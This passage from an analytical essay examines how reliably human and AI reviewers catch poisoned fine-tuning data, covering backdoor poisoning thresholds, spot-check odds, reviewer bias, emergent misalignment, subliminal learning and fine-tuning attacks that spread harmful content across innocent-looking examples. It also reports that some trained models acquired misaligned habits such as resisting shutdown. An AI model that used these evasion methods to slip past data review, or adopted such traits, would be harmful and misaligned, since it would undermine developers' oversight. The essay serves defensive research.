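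The two numbers in nearly every pair are about the same. Across all 48 comparisons on this code, each extra percentage point of detection came with about one extra point of false positives. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to turning a volume knob. The models became more willing to flag code but no better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. A team that saw only the rise in detection would think its prompt had improved the reviewer.

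However, the models could barely tell vulnerable code from safe code in the first place. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of the models' flags were correct, which is barely better than guessing. When a reviewer can't tell the two apart, its detection rate and false positive rate must rise and fall together. The experiment is therefore good evidence that context changes how readily models flag code, but weak evidence that context doesn't impair their judgement on tasks they can do well.

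Some of the extra detections were also right for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 passed nine vulnerable functions under a neutral prompt and then flagged them when told that a security expert had written them. It described the real flaw in two cases, was partly right in two and clearly wrong in five.

Averages can hide changes in individual verdicts. On average, the author's identity seemed to make no difference to Claude, but Claude missed 12 vulnerable functions only when the author was an expert and 15 others only when the author was a junior. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but a team that wants to know what its reviewer misses should compare individual verdicts as well as totals.

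### Trusting a report that says the code is safe

Many teams give AI reviewers the results of static analysis, which is software that looks for flaws in a program without running it. Unlike a job title, these results are something the reviewer can check against the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models do so by giving them vulnerable functions and their corrected versions, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely listed a safety check as present or as missing.

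False reassurance made the model deepseek-chat less accurate, but false alarms made it more accurate. It caught 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but only 64% with notes that wrongly listed the relevant check as present. It correctly cleared 67% of the corrected functions with true notes and 79% with notes that wrongly listed a check as missing.

Its written answers suggest why. The model usually looked for a check and found it when a note said it was missing, but often accepted a note saying the check was there and moved on. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances. Liu and Gao committed to a prediction before testing seven other models, and the results confirmed the overall pattern. Four of these models caught significantly fewer vulnerable functions after false reassurance, with drops of 13 to 19 points, while no model became significantly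 less accurate after a false alarm.

A simple change in willingness to flag can't explain this, because the models would then have followed both kinds of false note about equally. The difference seems to depend on whether the model checks the claim. The word "vulnerable" on its own in Shahriar and colleagues' prompts gave the models nothing specific to check, which may be why most of them followed it.

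When asked in a separate request to check only the notes, deepseek-chat rejected 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms, but it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so it wasn't a very reliable checker. Liu and Gao then added this check before the main review and showed the model which notes had failed. On new code with false reassurances, its detection rate rose from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Instructions in the main prompt were less dependable. The best one produced an 18-point gain in an early trial, but the gain was much smaller and no longer significant in a repeat test on other code.

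People trust machines too readily as well. Liu and Gao cite a review of medical research in which clinicians made mistakes by following incorrect advice from software. The human reviewers in the sabotage benchmark were in a similar position because they had an AI audit and limited time to check it.

### Comments that other people leave

Thornton's results look quite different from those of Shahriar and colleagues. Thornton tested eight models on code with and without misleading comments, such as claims that someone had already approved the program. The comments had no significant effect on any of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%.

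One possible explanation is that most of these flaws were easy. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, information about the author affected detection of flaws with an obvious signature about half as much as detection of flaws that required reasoning about the program. But Llama 3.3 missed 28% of Thornton's flaws, so not all of them were easy for it, and the comments still lowered its detection rate by only one point. The same model was among the most easily swayed in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment.

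The position of the misleading text may matter more. Thornton put it inside the code, where a model may treat it as part of the material under review, while Shahriar and colleagues put it in the request, as if it came from the person requesting the review. Nobody appears to have compared the two positions using the same models and code.

Thornton's result also has limits. The comments were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep revising them. Liu and Gao cite other work from 2026 in which tailored text around the code was far more effective. Thornton wrote the programs, most of which were 15 to 60 lines long, and did not measure false positives. A test of this size could also have missed an effect of about five percentage points.

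In a comparable experiment with human reviewers and honest comments, *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review a short change to a program. Some saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the bugs. The experiment tested whether the comment would help them find another bug of the same type and distract them from a bug of a different type.

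Seeing a comment about one bug helped reviewers find another of the same type when it was a type they seldom look for. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 (62%) found the other bug, compared with 2 of the 17 (12%) who did not. The comment made no clear difference when it concerned a type of bug that reviewers usually look for.

There was no clear sign that the comment distracted people. In the group with the seldom-checked bug, 14 of the 21 people who saw the comment (67%) found the bug of a different type, compared with 14 of the 17 who saw no comment (82%). In such small groups the gap could be chance, but the comment could also have made people more likely to miss that bug.

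So a specific, true comment can draw people's attention to something they know about but rarely check. True notes helped Liu and Gao's models much less, raising their accuracy by about two percentage points. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but perhaps the models were already checking for most of what the notes described and had more trouble deciding whether it was dangerous.

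Human reviewers also respond to who the author is. Spadini and colleagues cite a study of tens of thousands of proposed changes in two open-source projects that found reviewers' votes were strongly associated with how often they had worked with the author. Familiarity might have made reviewers lenient, or people who often work together might write better code for each other to review. The AI experiments avoid this ambiguity because they keep the code the same.

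### Tiredness, codes and refusals

Human reviewers lose attention as they read. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) discusses an analysis of 219,476 proposed changes to Java projects, in which the number of comments fell by about 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the tenth file would get about a fifth as many comments as the first. Tiredness may not be the only reason, since reviewers might see no need to repeat a comment or might find the important files listed first. Spadini and colleagues found no significant link between how tired participants said they were and the bugs they caught, but each participant read only one short change.

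An AI reviewer can start fresh on each example, so the thousandth need not get less attention than the first. This is an advantage with a large fine-tuning dataset, if the reviewer reads all of it rather than a small sample.

AI reviewers can also do things with encoded text that most people wouldn't attempt. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, for example, could sometimes decipher a secret code. A person might notice that the same text was odd, which would be enough to reject the dataset, but would need much longer to find out what it said. No experiment seems to have timed people and AI models on the same encoded data.

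AI reviewers also fail in ways that people rarely do. A model's safeguards can stop it from examining dangerous material at all, as happened with Claude Opus 4. A model can also mistake an instruction inside the material for one from its user, whereas a person who found a note telling reviewers to approve a dataset would probably become suspicious.

The consistency that helped the models' scores in the sabotage benchmark also has a drawback. If a company uses one model for every review, all the reviews will have much the same blind spots, and an attacker with access to that model can look for them beforehand. Human reviewers vary more, so it is harder to predict what a particular one will miss.

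## How does the volume of data change the odds?

Poisoned examples are harder to catch in a bigger dataset. For the backdoors that researchers have tested most, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset is small or large, so extra harmless data hides them without weakening their effect. The reviewer also has more to read and raises more false alarms. People tend to flag less when what they are looking for is rare. Still, even a few dozen poisoned examples give the reviewer a few dozen chances to notice something, though those chances help much less when every example has the same disguise.

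### How many poisoned examples are enough

In pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues, planting a backdoor in a model trained on more data didn't take more poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and used far more text for the larger ones. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents didn't work. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

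The same pattern held for fine-tuning. When the researchers varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) extended this work to classifiers, models that screen the requests people send to a chatbot and flag the dangerous ones. They fine-tuned classifiers on about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples and added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned ones. Thirty-two were enough to install a backdoor reliably at all three sizes. On a dataset like the one Anthropic uses for its own classifier, 32 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked on 67 of 100 test requests, and 128 produced one that worked on all 100. However, they trained only one model with each number of poisoned examples on that dataset.

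A constant number of poisoned examples may not be enough for every kind of attack. A trigger phrase almost never occurs in ordinary examples, so training on them doesn't counteract what the model has learned to do when it sees the phrase. But if an attacker wants a model to be rude to everyone, every polite example in the dataset counteracts the poison, and the attacker would presumably need to poison a certain share of the data.

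Some evidence suggests that harmless data matters when it relates to the same behaviour as the poison. When Bowers and colleagues added correctly labelled examples that resembled the poisoned ones, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from about 32 to 256. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the poison's effect depends on the harmless data around it. None of these results establishes a minimum share of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues also note that they tested only a narrow set of backdoors, and that more complicated behaviour might take more data to teach.

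### Checking a random sample

How well spot checks work depends greatly on whether poisoning takes a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the data. Bowers and colleagues note that developers might discover poisoning by reading random training examples, but that this is less likely to work when there are fewer poisoned examples to find.

Suppose a dataset of *N* examples contains *k* poisoned ones, and a reviewer reads a random sample of *n*. Each poisoned example has a chance of *n*/*N* of landing in the sample. If the reviewer recognises a share *d* of the poisoned examples they read, independently of one another, the chance of finding at least one is about

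1 − (1 − *dn*/*N*)ᵏ.

The largest of these training sets has 32 poisoned examples among 33,000. A random sample of 500 would include at least one of them about 39% of the time, but the reviewer must also recognise it. With a detection rate of 35%, which is within the range for the students who picked out poisoned film reviews, the reviewer would find at least one only about 16% of the time. In about five out of six spot checks, the reviewer would find nothing, and the developer might take that as reassurance.

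A sample of the same size is much more likely to contain a poisoned example if the dataset is smaller. With 32 poisoned examples, a sample of 500 contains at least one 87% of the time in a dataset of 8,000 examples, 63% of the time in a dataset of 16,500, and only 5% of the time in a dataset of 330,000.

A random sample must include about 2,950 of the 33,000 examples to have a 95% chance of containing at least one of the 32. A reviewer who catches 35% of such examples would have to read about 8,400, a quarter of the dataset, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

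If an attack instead needs 1% of the data, whatever the size of the dataset, the attacker would have to add about 330 poisoned examples to the same 33,000. A sample of 500 would then almost always contain several, and the reviewer who catches 35% of the poisoned examples they read would find at least one 83% of the time. That figure stays about the same if the dataset grows to a million examples, because the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable defence against attacks that need a fixed share of the data, but a poor one against a backdoor that needs only a few dozen examples.

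### Reading everything

A developer who can't rely on a sample can have a person or an AI model read all 33,000 examples. A reviewer with a detection rate of 35% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 11 of the 32 poisoned examples and about 330 harmless ones, so only about 3% of the flags would be correct.

A developer who needs to confirm just one poisoned example can investigate the 341 flags in random order and will reach one after about 28 flags on average. If each flag takes ten minutes, that is about five hours' work, compared with 57 hours for all 341.

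A false positive rate of 1% is optimistic, though. OpenAI's moderation tool had a rate of 10.75% on HelpSteer, which would produce about 3,500 false alarms in a dataset of 33,000 examples. The number of false alarms also grows in proportion to the amount of harmless data. If the dataset grew tenfold and the number of poisoned examples stayed at 32, the reviewer with a 1% false positive rate would raise 3,300 false alarms for the same 11 correct flags.

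Bowers and colleagues left to future work both exhaustive automated review and human or automated review of changes to the dataset. They suggested that an insider might favour poisoning over other kinds of sabotage partly because companies lack a standard process for reviewing data. They recommended restricting access to the fine-tuning dataset, which doesn't depend on anyone spotting the poisoned data.

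### What a heavy load does to code reviewers

So far we have assumed that the reviewer recognises 35% of the poisoned data, however much there is to read. Real reviewers probably recognise a smaller share as the amount of data grows.

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) covers 139 papers, several of which bear on workload. Kononenko and colleagues found that 54% to 56% of the code reviews they examined had missed bugs, and that changes were more likely to contain bugs if reviewers had a long queue at the time. Thongtanunam and colleagues found that files that later turned out to be defective had received faster reviews from fewer people. Santos and Nunes found that larger changes received fewer comments for their size.

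These are associations in project records, and workload may not be the cause. A long queue often means that a deadline is near, when authors may also be writing worse code. A large change has more places for a bug, so reviewers could miss more bugs in it without being less careful. Baum and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running an experiment, and also found that people reviewed larger and more complex changes less well. People with more working memory were better at finding defects that involved several separate parts of the code.

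In Chromium OS, too, reviewers were more likely to miss a security defect in a change that touched many directories. But the numbers of files and changed lines correlated so strongly with the number of directories that *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* kept only the number of directories in its model. The apparent effect of scattered changes may therefore be partly an effect of size. The review times in that comparison are a poor measure of reading speed because they ran from the start of the review to the final decision, including any days when nobody was reading.

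At least when a reviewer can judge each example alone, a fine-tuning dataset is more like a long queue of small changes than one enormous change, so findings on reading speed and queue length are more relevant. Several of the studies that Davila and Nunes cover count a review as hasty if it is faster than 200 lines of code an hour. At that pace, 33,000 examples of ten lines each would take 1,650 hours, most of a working year. Prose is quicker to read than code, but even at a minute per example the job would take 550 hours. If a company gave one person a week to do it, that person would have to skim.

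### People miss what they rarely see

Volume also changes how often a reviewer comes across anything bad. Psychologists have spent two decades studying how that frequency affects detection, mostly with pictures. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

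An early reply, Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), argued that people had seen the targets they missed. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and other objects. Ten worked as in the earlier experiment. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 19% when a tenth did, and 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their final miss rates at the same three frequencies were 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" and often realised their mistake a moment too late.

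That explanation fits a task in which people take under three seconds per image. It is less convincing for someone who spends a minute on a training example. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty key presses explained the errors of radiologists, who study a scan for 30 to 90 seconds.

Radiologists, however, showed a similar effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cancer cases from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

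The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since one was real work and the other was a test. But as Evans and colleagues point out, one would expect people to try harder with apparently real patients. The experiment closely resembles data review in that the readers were experts, worked at their own pace, and were looking for signs that were often faint.

The effect could greatly change the calculation for 33,000 examples, of which 32 are poisoned, because the students who read film reviews worked on pages where half of the texts were poisoned. On the standard bell-curve model of such judgements, a shift as large as the radiologists' would cut a detection rate of 35% to about 15%. A spot check of 500 examples would then have a 7% chance of finding any poison instead of 16%, and a full read would find about 5 of the 32 poisoned examples instead of 11. This is a rough guess, since nobody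 knows whether the shift would be the same for text.

At 32 in 33,000, or just under 0.1%, poison is also rarer than the targets in most experiments. The closest evidence comes from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs used a very large-scale, mobile-phone-style task to study targets too rare for an ordinary laboratory experiment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched simulated luggage for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

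Mitroff thinks the players adjusted to how often each item turned up. If he is right, a data reviewer who regularly finds ordinary faults, such as rude answers or leaked phone numbers, might stay alert to those and still miss a kind of poisoned example that almost never appears. The rare items could also have been harder to see, which would explain some of the gap.

### Less willing to flag, or less able to see

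A reviewer who has become more reluctant to flag data differs from one who can no longer tell good data from bad, because the reluctant reviewer misses more bad data but also raises fewer false alarms.

The evidence mostly points to reluctance to report rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly. Professionals showed no clear difference from novices. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, the false positive rate was also somewhat lower in the clinic than in the test (20% against 27%), although the difference could be due to chance.

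The average shift in willingness was very large but probably overstated. Smaller studies reported bigger effects, which often happens when journals prefer striking results, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few had them in less than 1%.

Feedback made the effect stronger. People who were told after every image whether they had been right became more reluctant than people who got no feedback, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Reviewers of training data seldom find out whether an example was poisoned, so the effect may be weaker for them.

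The effect might even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline items in it. Judging whether a response is suspicious seems more like sorting borderline cases than finding a hammer among toys. A reviewer who has seen nothing wrong in 5,000 examples might start flagging harmless oddities, and the main harm from volume would then be more false alarms.

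Other explanations for the misses remain possible. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of them to drifting attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Results are mixed for having two people search. Becker and colleagues improved detection by mixing in extra images with known targets, but mainly when those targets closely resembled the real ones. Their eye-tracking results suggested that the extra images drew people's gaze towards similar features and didn't make people more willing to answer "yes", so the misses may have more than one cause.

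### AI reviewers and long datasets

Rarity by itself shouldn't lower the detection rate of an AI reviewer that starts fresh on each example. But false alarms still accumulate, as they do with a human reviewer, and the developer's reaction to them can lower the rate. A developer with 330 false alarms to clear may well complain about them in the prompt, and such complaints made the models in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment miss more flaws.

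A model reviewing a whole dataset has to take in many examples at once, and it too can struggle with the length. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent mostly missed the poisoning in the HelpSteer mixture, where 10 of the 1,000 examples were poisoned, unless it had a summary from a cheaper model that had read the dataset in chunks of 100.

Chunks of that size would turn 33,000 examples into 330 chunks. With 32 poisoned examples scattered at random, about 30 chunks would contain any, usually just one. The HelpSteer test averaged one poisoned example per chunk, so spotting the poison within a chunk should be about equally hard in both cases. But the agent would also receive about 300 summaries of harmless chunks, each of which might still include something odd, and would have to decide which to follow up.

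Putting the whole dataset into a single prompt would avoid splitting it into chunks, but a model may overlook details in an input that long even if it fits. These audits don't show how well a model can pick out 32 examples from so much text. A developer can test this by giving the model the same known bad examples alone, in a chunk and in the full dataset, then comparing its verdicts.

### Thirty-two chances or one

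The strongest reason for optimism is that the attacker has to get every poisoned example past the reviewer. If a reviewer reads the full dataset and has a 35% chance of recognising each of 32 poisoned examples, independently of the others, the chance of missing them all is 0.65³², or about one in a million. Even at 15%, the reviewer would miss them all less than 1% of the time. Under these assumptions, even a mediocre reviewer who reads everything is very likely to expose the attack, provided someone follows up the flags.

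The calculation depends heavily on each copy giving the reviewer an independent chance to catch the poison. That holds if 35% means that a reviewer knows what the poison looks like but is alert enough to notice it only about a third of the time. But it could also mean that about a third of reviewers would recognise this particular disguise and the rest wouldn't. A reviewer who doesn't recognise it in the first copy won't recognise it in the thirty-second, so all 32 copies together give that reviewer only one chance.

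Poisoned examples from one source are likely to share a disguise, because they all have to teach the model the same thing. The table shows how much this matters for 32 poisoned examples among 33,000, with a detection rate of 35% and a false positive rate of 1%. In the shared-disguise column, the reviewer recognises either all of the poisoned examples or none.

| Examples read | Chance that they include poison | Chance of finding poison if recognitions are independent | Chance of finding poison if all share one disguise | False alarms |
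|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 16% | 14% | 5 |
| 2,950 | 95% | 64% | 33% | 29 |
| 8,400 | Over 99% | 95% | 35% | 84 |
| 33,000 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 35% | 330 |

Dependence hardly matters with a small sample, because the reviewer rarely sees more than one poisoned example, but it matters a great deal with a full read. If the disguise fools the reviewer either every time or never, reading 33,000 examples instead of 2,950 raises the chance of catching the poisoning by only two percentage points and adds about 300 false alarms. The developer would do better to give the sample to a second reviewer with different blind spots.

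Real reviewers presumably fall between the two columns, missing some examples by chance and others because of blind spots. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, against the 6.8% expected if each miss were random. In another type, repeated misses were no more common than expected by chance.

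Code reviewers also miss some kinds of flaw more than others. In Chromium OS, all 10 recorded data-processing errors had escaped review, as had 16 of the 17 faulty type conversions, where a program treats one kind of data as another. These aren't true miss rates, but they suggest that when reviewers don't recognise a kind of flaw, they may be little more likely to catch at least one of ten such flaws than to catch a single one.

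A reviewer is more likely to catch some of the poisoned examples if they use several different disguises. If the 32 poisoned examples came in four unrelated disguises, and the reviewer had a 35% chance of recognising each disguise, a full read would find at least one 82% of the time.

Repetition can also expose poisoned examples, since a phrase that looks innocent once may look strange the tenth time. But a random sample of 500 would contain two or more of the 32 poisoned examples only about 8% of the time, so the reviewer would seldom have two to compare. A reviewer who read the full dataset would encounter them about 1,000 examples apart on average, and few people would remember an unremarkable phrase for that long. A simple program that counts repeated phrases could find it in seconds.

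## Where does the comparison between code and training data break down?

The comparison breaks down because a reviewer can read a training example without knowing what it will do to a model. A flaw in code is in the code itself, and a reviewer who finds it can usually work out the damage. A training example has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, and that effect depends on the other examples, the model and even when training stops. Detection rates from code review are therefore a fair guide for some poisoned data, too optimistic for some and useless for the rest.

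### The argument from code to data

Anyone who uses code-review rates to predict how often reviewers will catch poisoned data is assuming four things:

1. The harmful item contains something that a competent reader could recognise as wrong.
2. A reader who recognises it can work out roughly what harm it will do.
3. The harm depends only on things that the reviewer can also inspect.
4. A reviewer who is unsure can run the item and see what happens.

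If all four conditions hold for both code and data, what reviewers catch depends mostly on their attention, knowledge and workload, which should affect both kinds of review similarly.

Code meets these conditions well, though not perfectly. In the Zurich experiment with the SQL injection, reviewers could see the vulnerable command and work out what an attacker might type. Typing it into a working copy of the program would have shown within a minute whether the attack worked. But the September 2018 change to event-stream contained nothing malicious. The harmful code arrived later in another package, and even then it did nothing except on the target's systems. Training data has the same problems to a much greater degree.

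### A visible flaw with an unforeseen effect

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. The requests didn't ask for flaws, and the responses didn't mention them. The trained model wrote insecure code, as expected. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when the questions had nothing to do with code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to broadly harmful behavior.

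Betley and colleagues trained models on two more datasets to find out whether the code alone was responsible.

| Dataset | What the user requested | What the response contained | Broad misalignment in the 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Teaching | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code as in the insecure dataset | No |

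How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

A reviewer could have rejected the insecure dataset without foreseeing any of this, just by noticing an ordinary security flaw, as the Zurich participants had to. Every response gave the reviewer another chance to notice one. A reviewer who spots only 12% of flaws, the Zurich rate when nobody mentioned security, would have a 92% chance of spotting at least one in 20 responses, assuming the chances are independent (1 − 0.88²⁰).

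Telling the insecure dataset from the teaching one is harder, because the responses are identical. The reviewer would have to read the requests and notice that nobody had asked for the flaws. Even then, most reviewers would probably have expected the trained model to write bad code, but not to praise Nazis. A developer who wanted examples of insecure code, say to build a tool that finds flaws, might therefore have accepted the dataset.

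The teaching dataset was less harmless than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the requests in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Egler and colleagues counted insecure code for teaching as harmless when they tested auditing agents, but an agent that flagged it might have been right if the developer was training GPT-4.1.

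In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, and that grew stronger after training on bad code or bad advice. Boosting this pattern in the original model made it malicious, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. On their account, a model learns many characters from its pre-training text. A malicious character would slip flaws into somebody's code, so training on such responses brings out the whole character. A helpful assistant could write the same code for a teacher who asked for it, which would explain why the teaching dataset did so much less harm.

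If that is right, a reviewer of training data should ask whether a response is correct and also what kind of assistant would have written it. A code reviewer can often skip the second question, because a flawed program behaves the same way whether its author was malicious or careless.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice made the models slightly more misaligned on average than obviously wrong advice did. This difference may not be real, because the scoring didn't count absurd answers as misaligned, and obviously wrong advice produced more of those. Even so, an error that is harder to notice isn't necessarily less harmful.

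Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of training datasets. The researchers scored 63% under generous marking, which accepted any bad habit that the dataset caused, and many datasets caused several. When only the habit that each dataset was meant to cause counted, they chose correctly from a list of eight 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The best AI model scored 86% on the looser measure and 57% on the stricter one. When it missed the intended habit, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which raised its looser score a lot because 67% of the datasets happened to cause that habit. The model still did much better than the researchers, but its predictions were less reliable than 86% suggests.

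### The same data can have different effects

Running a program twice on the same input usually gives the same result, but training a model twice on the same data often doesn't. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice, with different random seeds (numbers that determine random details such as the order of the examples). Only two models, both very large, became significantly more misaligned in both runs than after training on secure code. Three others did so in only one run.

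Whether misalignment appeared also depended on when training stopped. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment until later. A reviewer who judged the insecure dataset safe would therefore have been right about only some of these runs.

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that effects carry over between models more often than this implies. They found 6,575 datasets by testing on one small model, and 72% of these datasets had the same unwanted effect on all five other models tested. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect AI reviewers predicted correctly and 53% for those that fooled every AI reviewer. So the effects that are hardest to foresee are also less dependable, and some of them disappeared when the researchers trained the same model again.

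The effect of training data can depend as much on the surrounding examples as on the model. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the model on those lists. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained a particular name, and never otherwise. The model apparently learned when to answer in German from the contrast with the ordinary lists. In a more worrying version, the dataset contained examples of a model cheating on tasks, and adding ordinary examples raised the share of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when a certain instruction was present.

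Two harmless code changes can also combine into a flaw, but a reviewer who sees both can reason about how they interact, whereas nobody could have predicted the German answers from reading the lists.

A reviewer who identifies every bad example still won't know which ones make the trained model misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran a harmfulness filter on a dataset of half good and half bad advice. The filter separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998), better than scores based on influence functions did (0.917). Yet choosing examples by influence was at least as effective as choosing them with the filter for changing how misaligned the trained model became.

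In another experiment, a model trained entirely on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the figure to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. The most influential examples varied between models, so a reviewer couldn't simply learn to recognize them.

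### Why a trial run settles less than running a program

A developer can train a test model on the data and question it, which is similar to running code. This would catch emergent misalignment in its original form. Training a model costs more than running a program, but the bigger difficulty is knowing what to ask.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations and trained GPT-4o on the result. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when they told the model to format its answers as Python code, so a developer who asked only the standard questions would have missed the problem.

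The result also casts doubt on earlier estimates of how much bad data it takes to misalign a model. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. They tested with standard questions, so the true thresholds are probably lower. They also found that the internal pattern linked to malicious characters had already strengthened when 5% of the data was bad, which also suggests lower thresholds.

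Software tests can also miss harmful behavior that appears only under certain conditions, as event-stream's dormant code shows. But once somebody suspects a program, they can search its code for the condition that activates the harmful part, whereas a trained model has no line of code that states the condition. Training a different model, or using only part of the data, might not produce the effect, so the only fully representative test is the real training run.

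### Examples that are harmless one at a time

Suppose every poisoned example is one that an honest person could have submitted. A reviewer who judges each example alone can't tell a poisoned example from the same example submitted honestly, and will flag both equally often. The detection rate then equals the false positive rate, however skilled the reviewer is. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, 1% of the flags will be correct, which is no better than picking examples at random.

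Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that harmful information can lie in the pattern across many training examples while each one looks ordinary. They considered customers who fine-tune a company's model so that it will help with something it normally refuses. Their argument assumes that companies have to allow some innocent requests that touch on harmful subjects, and that a model's innocent answers naturally vary. Data they built to hide information in this way got past the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

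This limit applies only to reviewers who see one example at a time and don't remember the others. Davies and colleagues left open how well a reviewer could do by comparing examples, though they expect comparison to be difficult in a large dataset. They also tested only multiple-choice answers.

Reviewers who already know the pattern have a much easier job. *Phantom Transfer* includes a reconstruction of this kind of data. An AI judge given a full description of the scheme caught all the encoded examples and flagged none of the ordinary ones. But the ordinary examples were a different type of question, so the judge never had to tell a poisoned example from a similar clean one.

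Davies and colleagues point out that large codebases are open to similar attacks, since many subtle flaws could cause a failure only in combination. But the parts of a program refer to one another by name, and a code reviewer can use software to follow those references. Two training examples may be connected only through the model that learns from both.

### A trait in unrelated data

Comparing examples is unlikely to help against subliminal learning, in which a preference passes from one model to another through lists of numbers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported telling one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and having it write such lists. They removed anything that referred to the preference, then trained a second copy, the student, on the lists, and the student still picked up the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues,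 2026) reports that the same thing happens when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

The effect occurs under fairly narrow conditions. The teacher and student generally have to start as the same model. Blank and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, found the effect in open models only when they trained a small LoRA add-on instead of the whole model.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model. With the best add-on size, the share of answers about its favourite animal that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they tested the trained model without its usual system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. With dolphins, no add-on size produced the effect. Still, LoRA is popular, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 through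 OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public.

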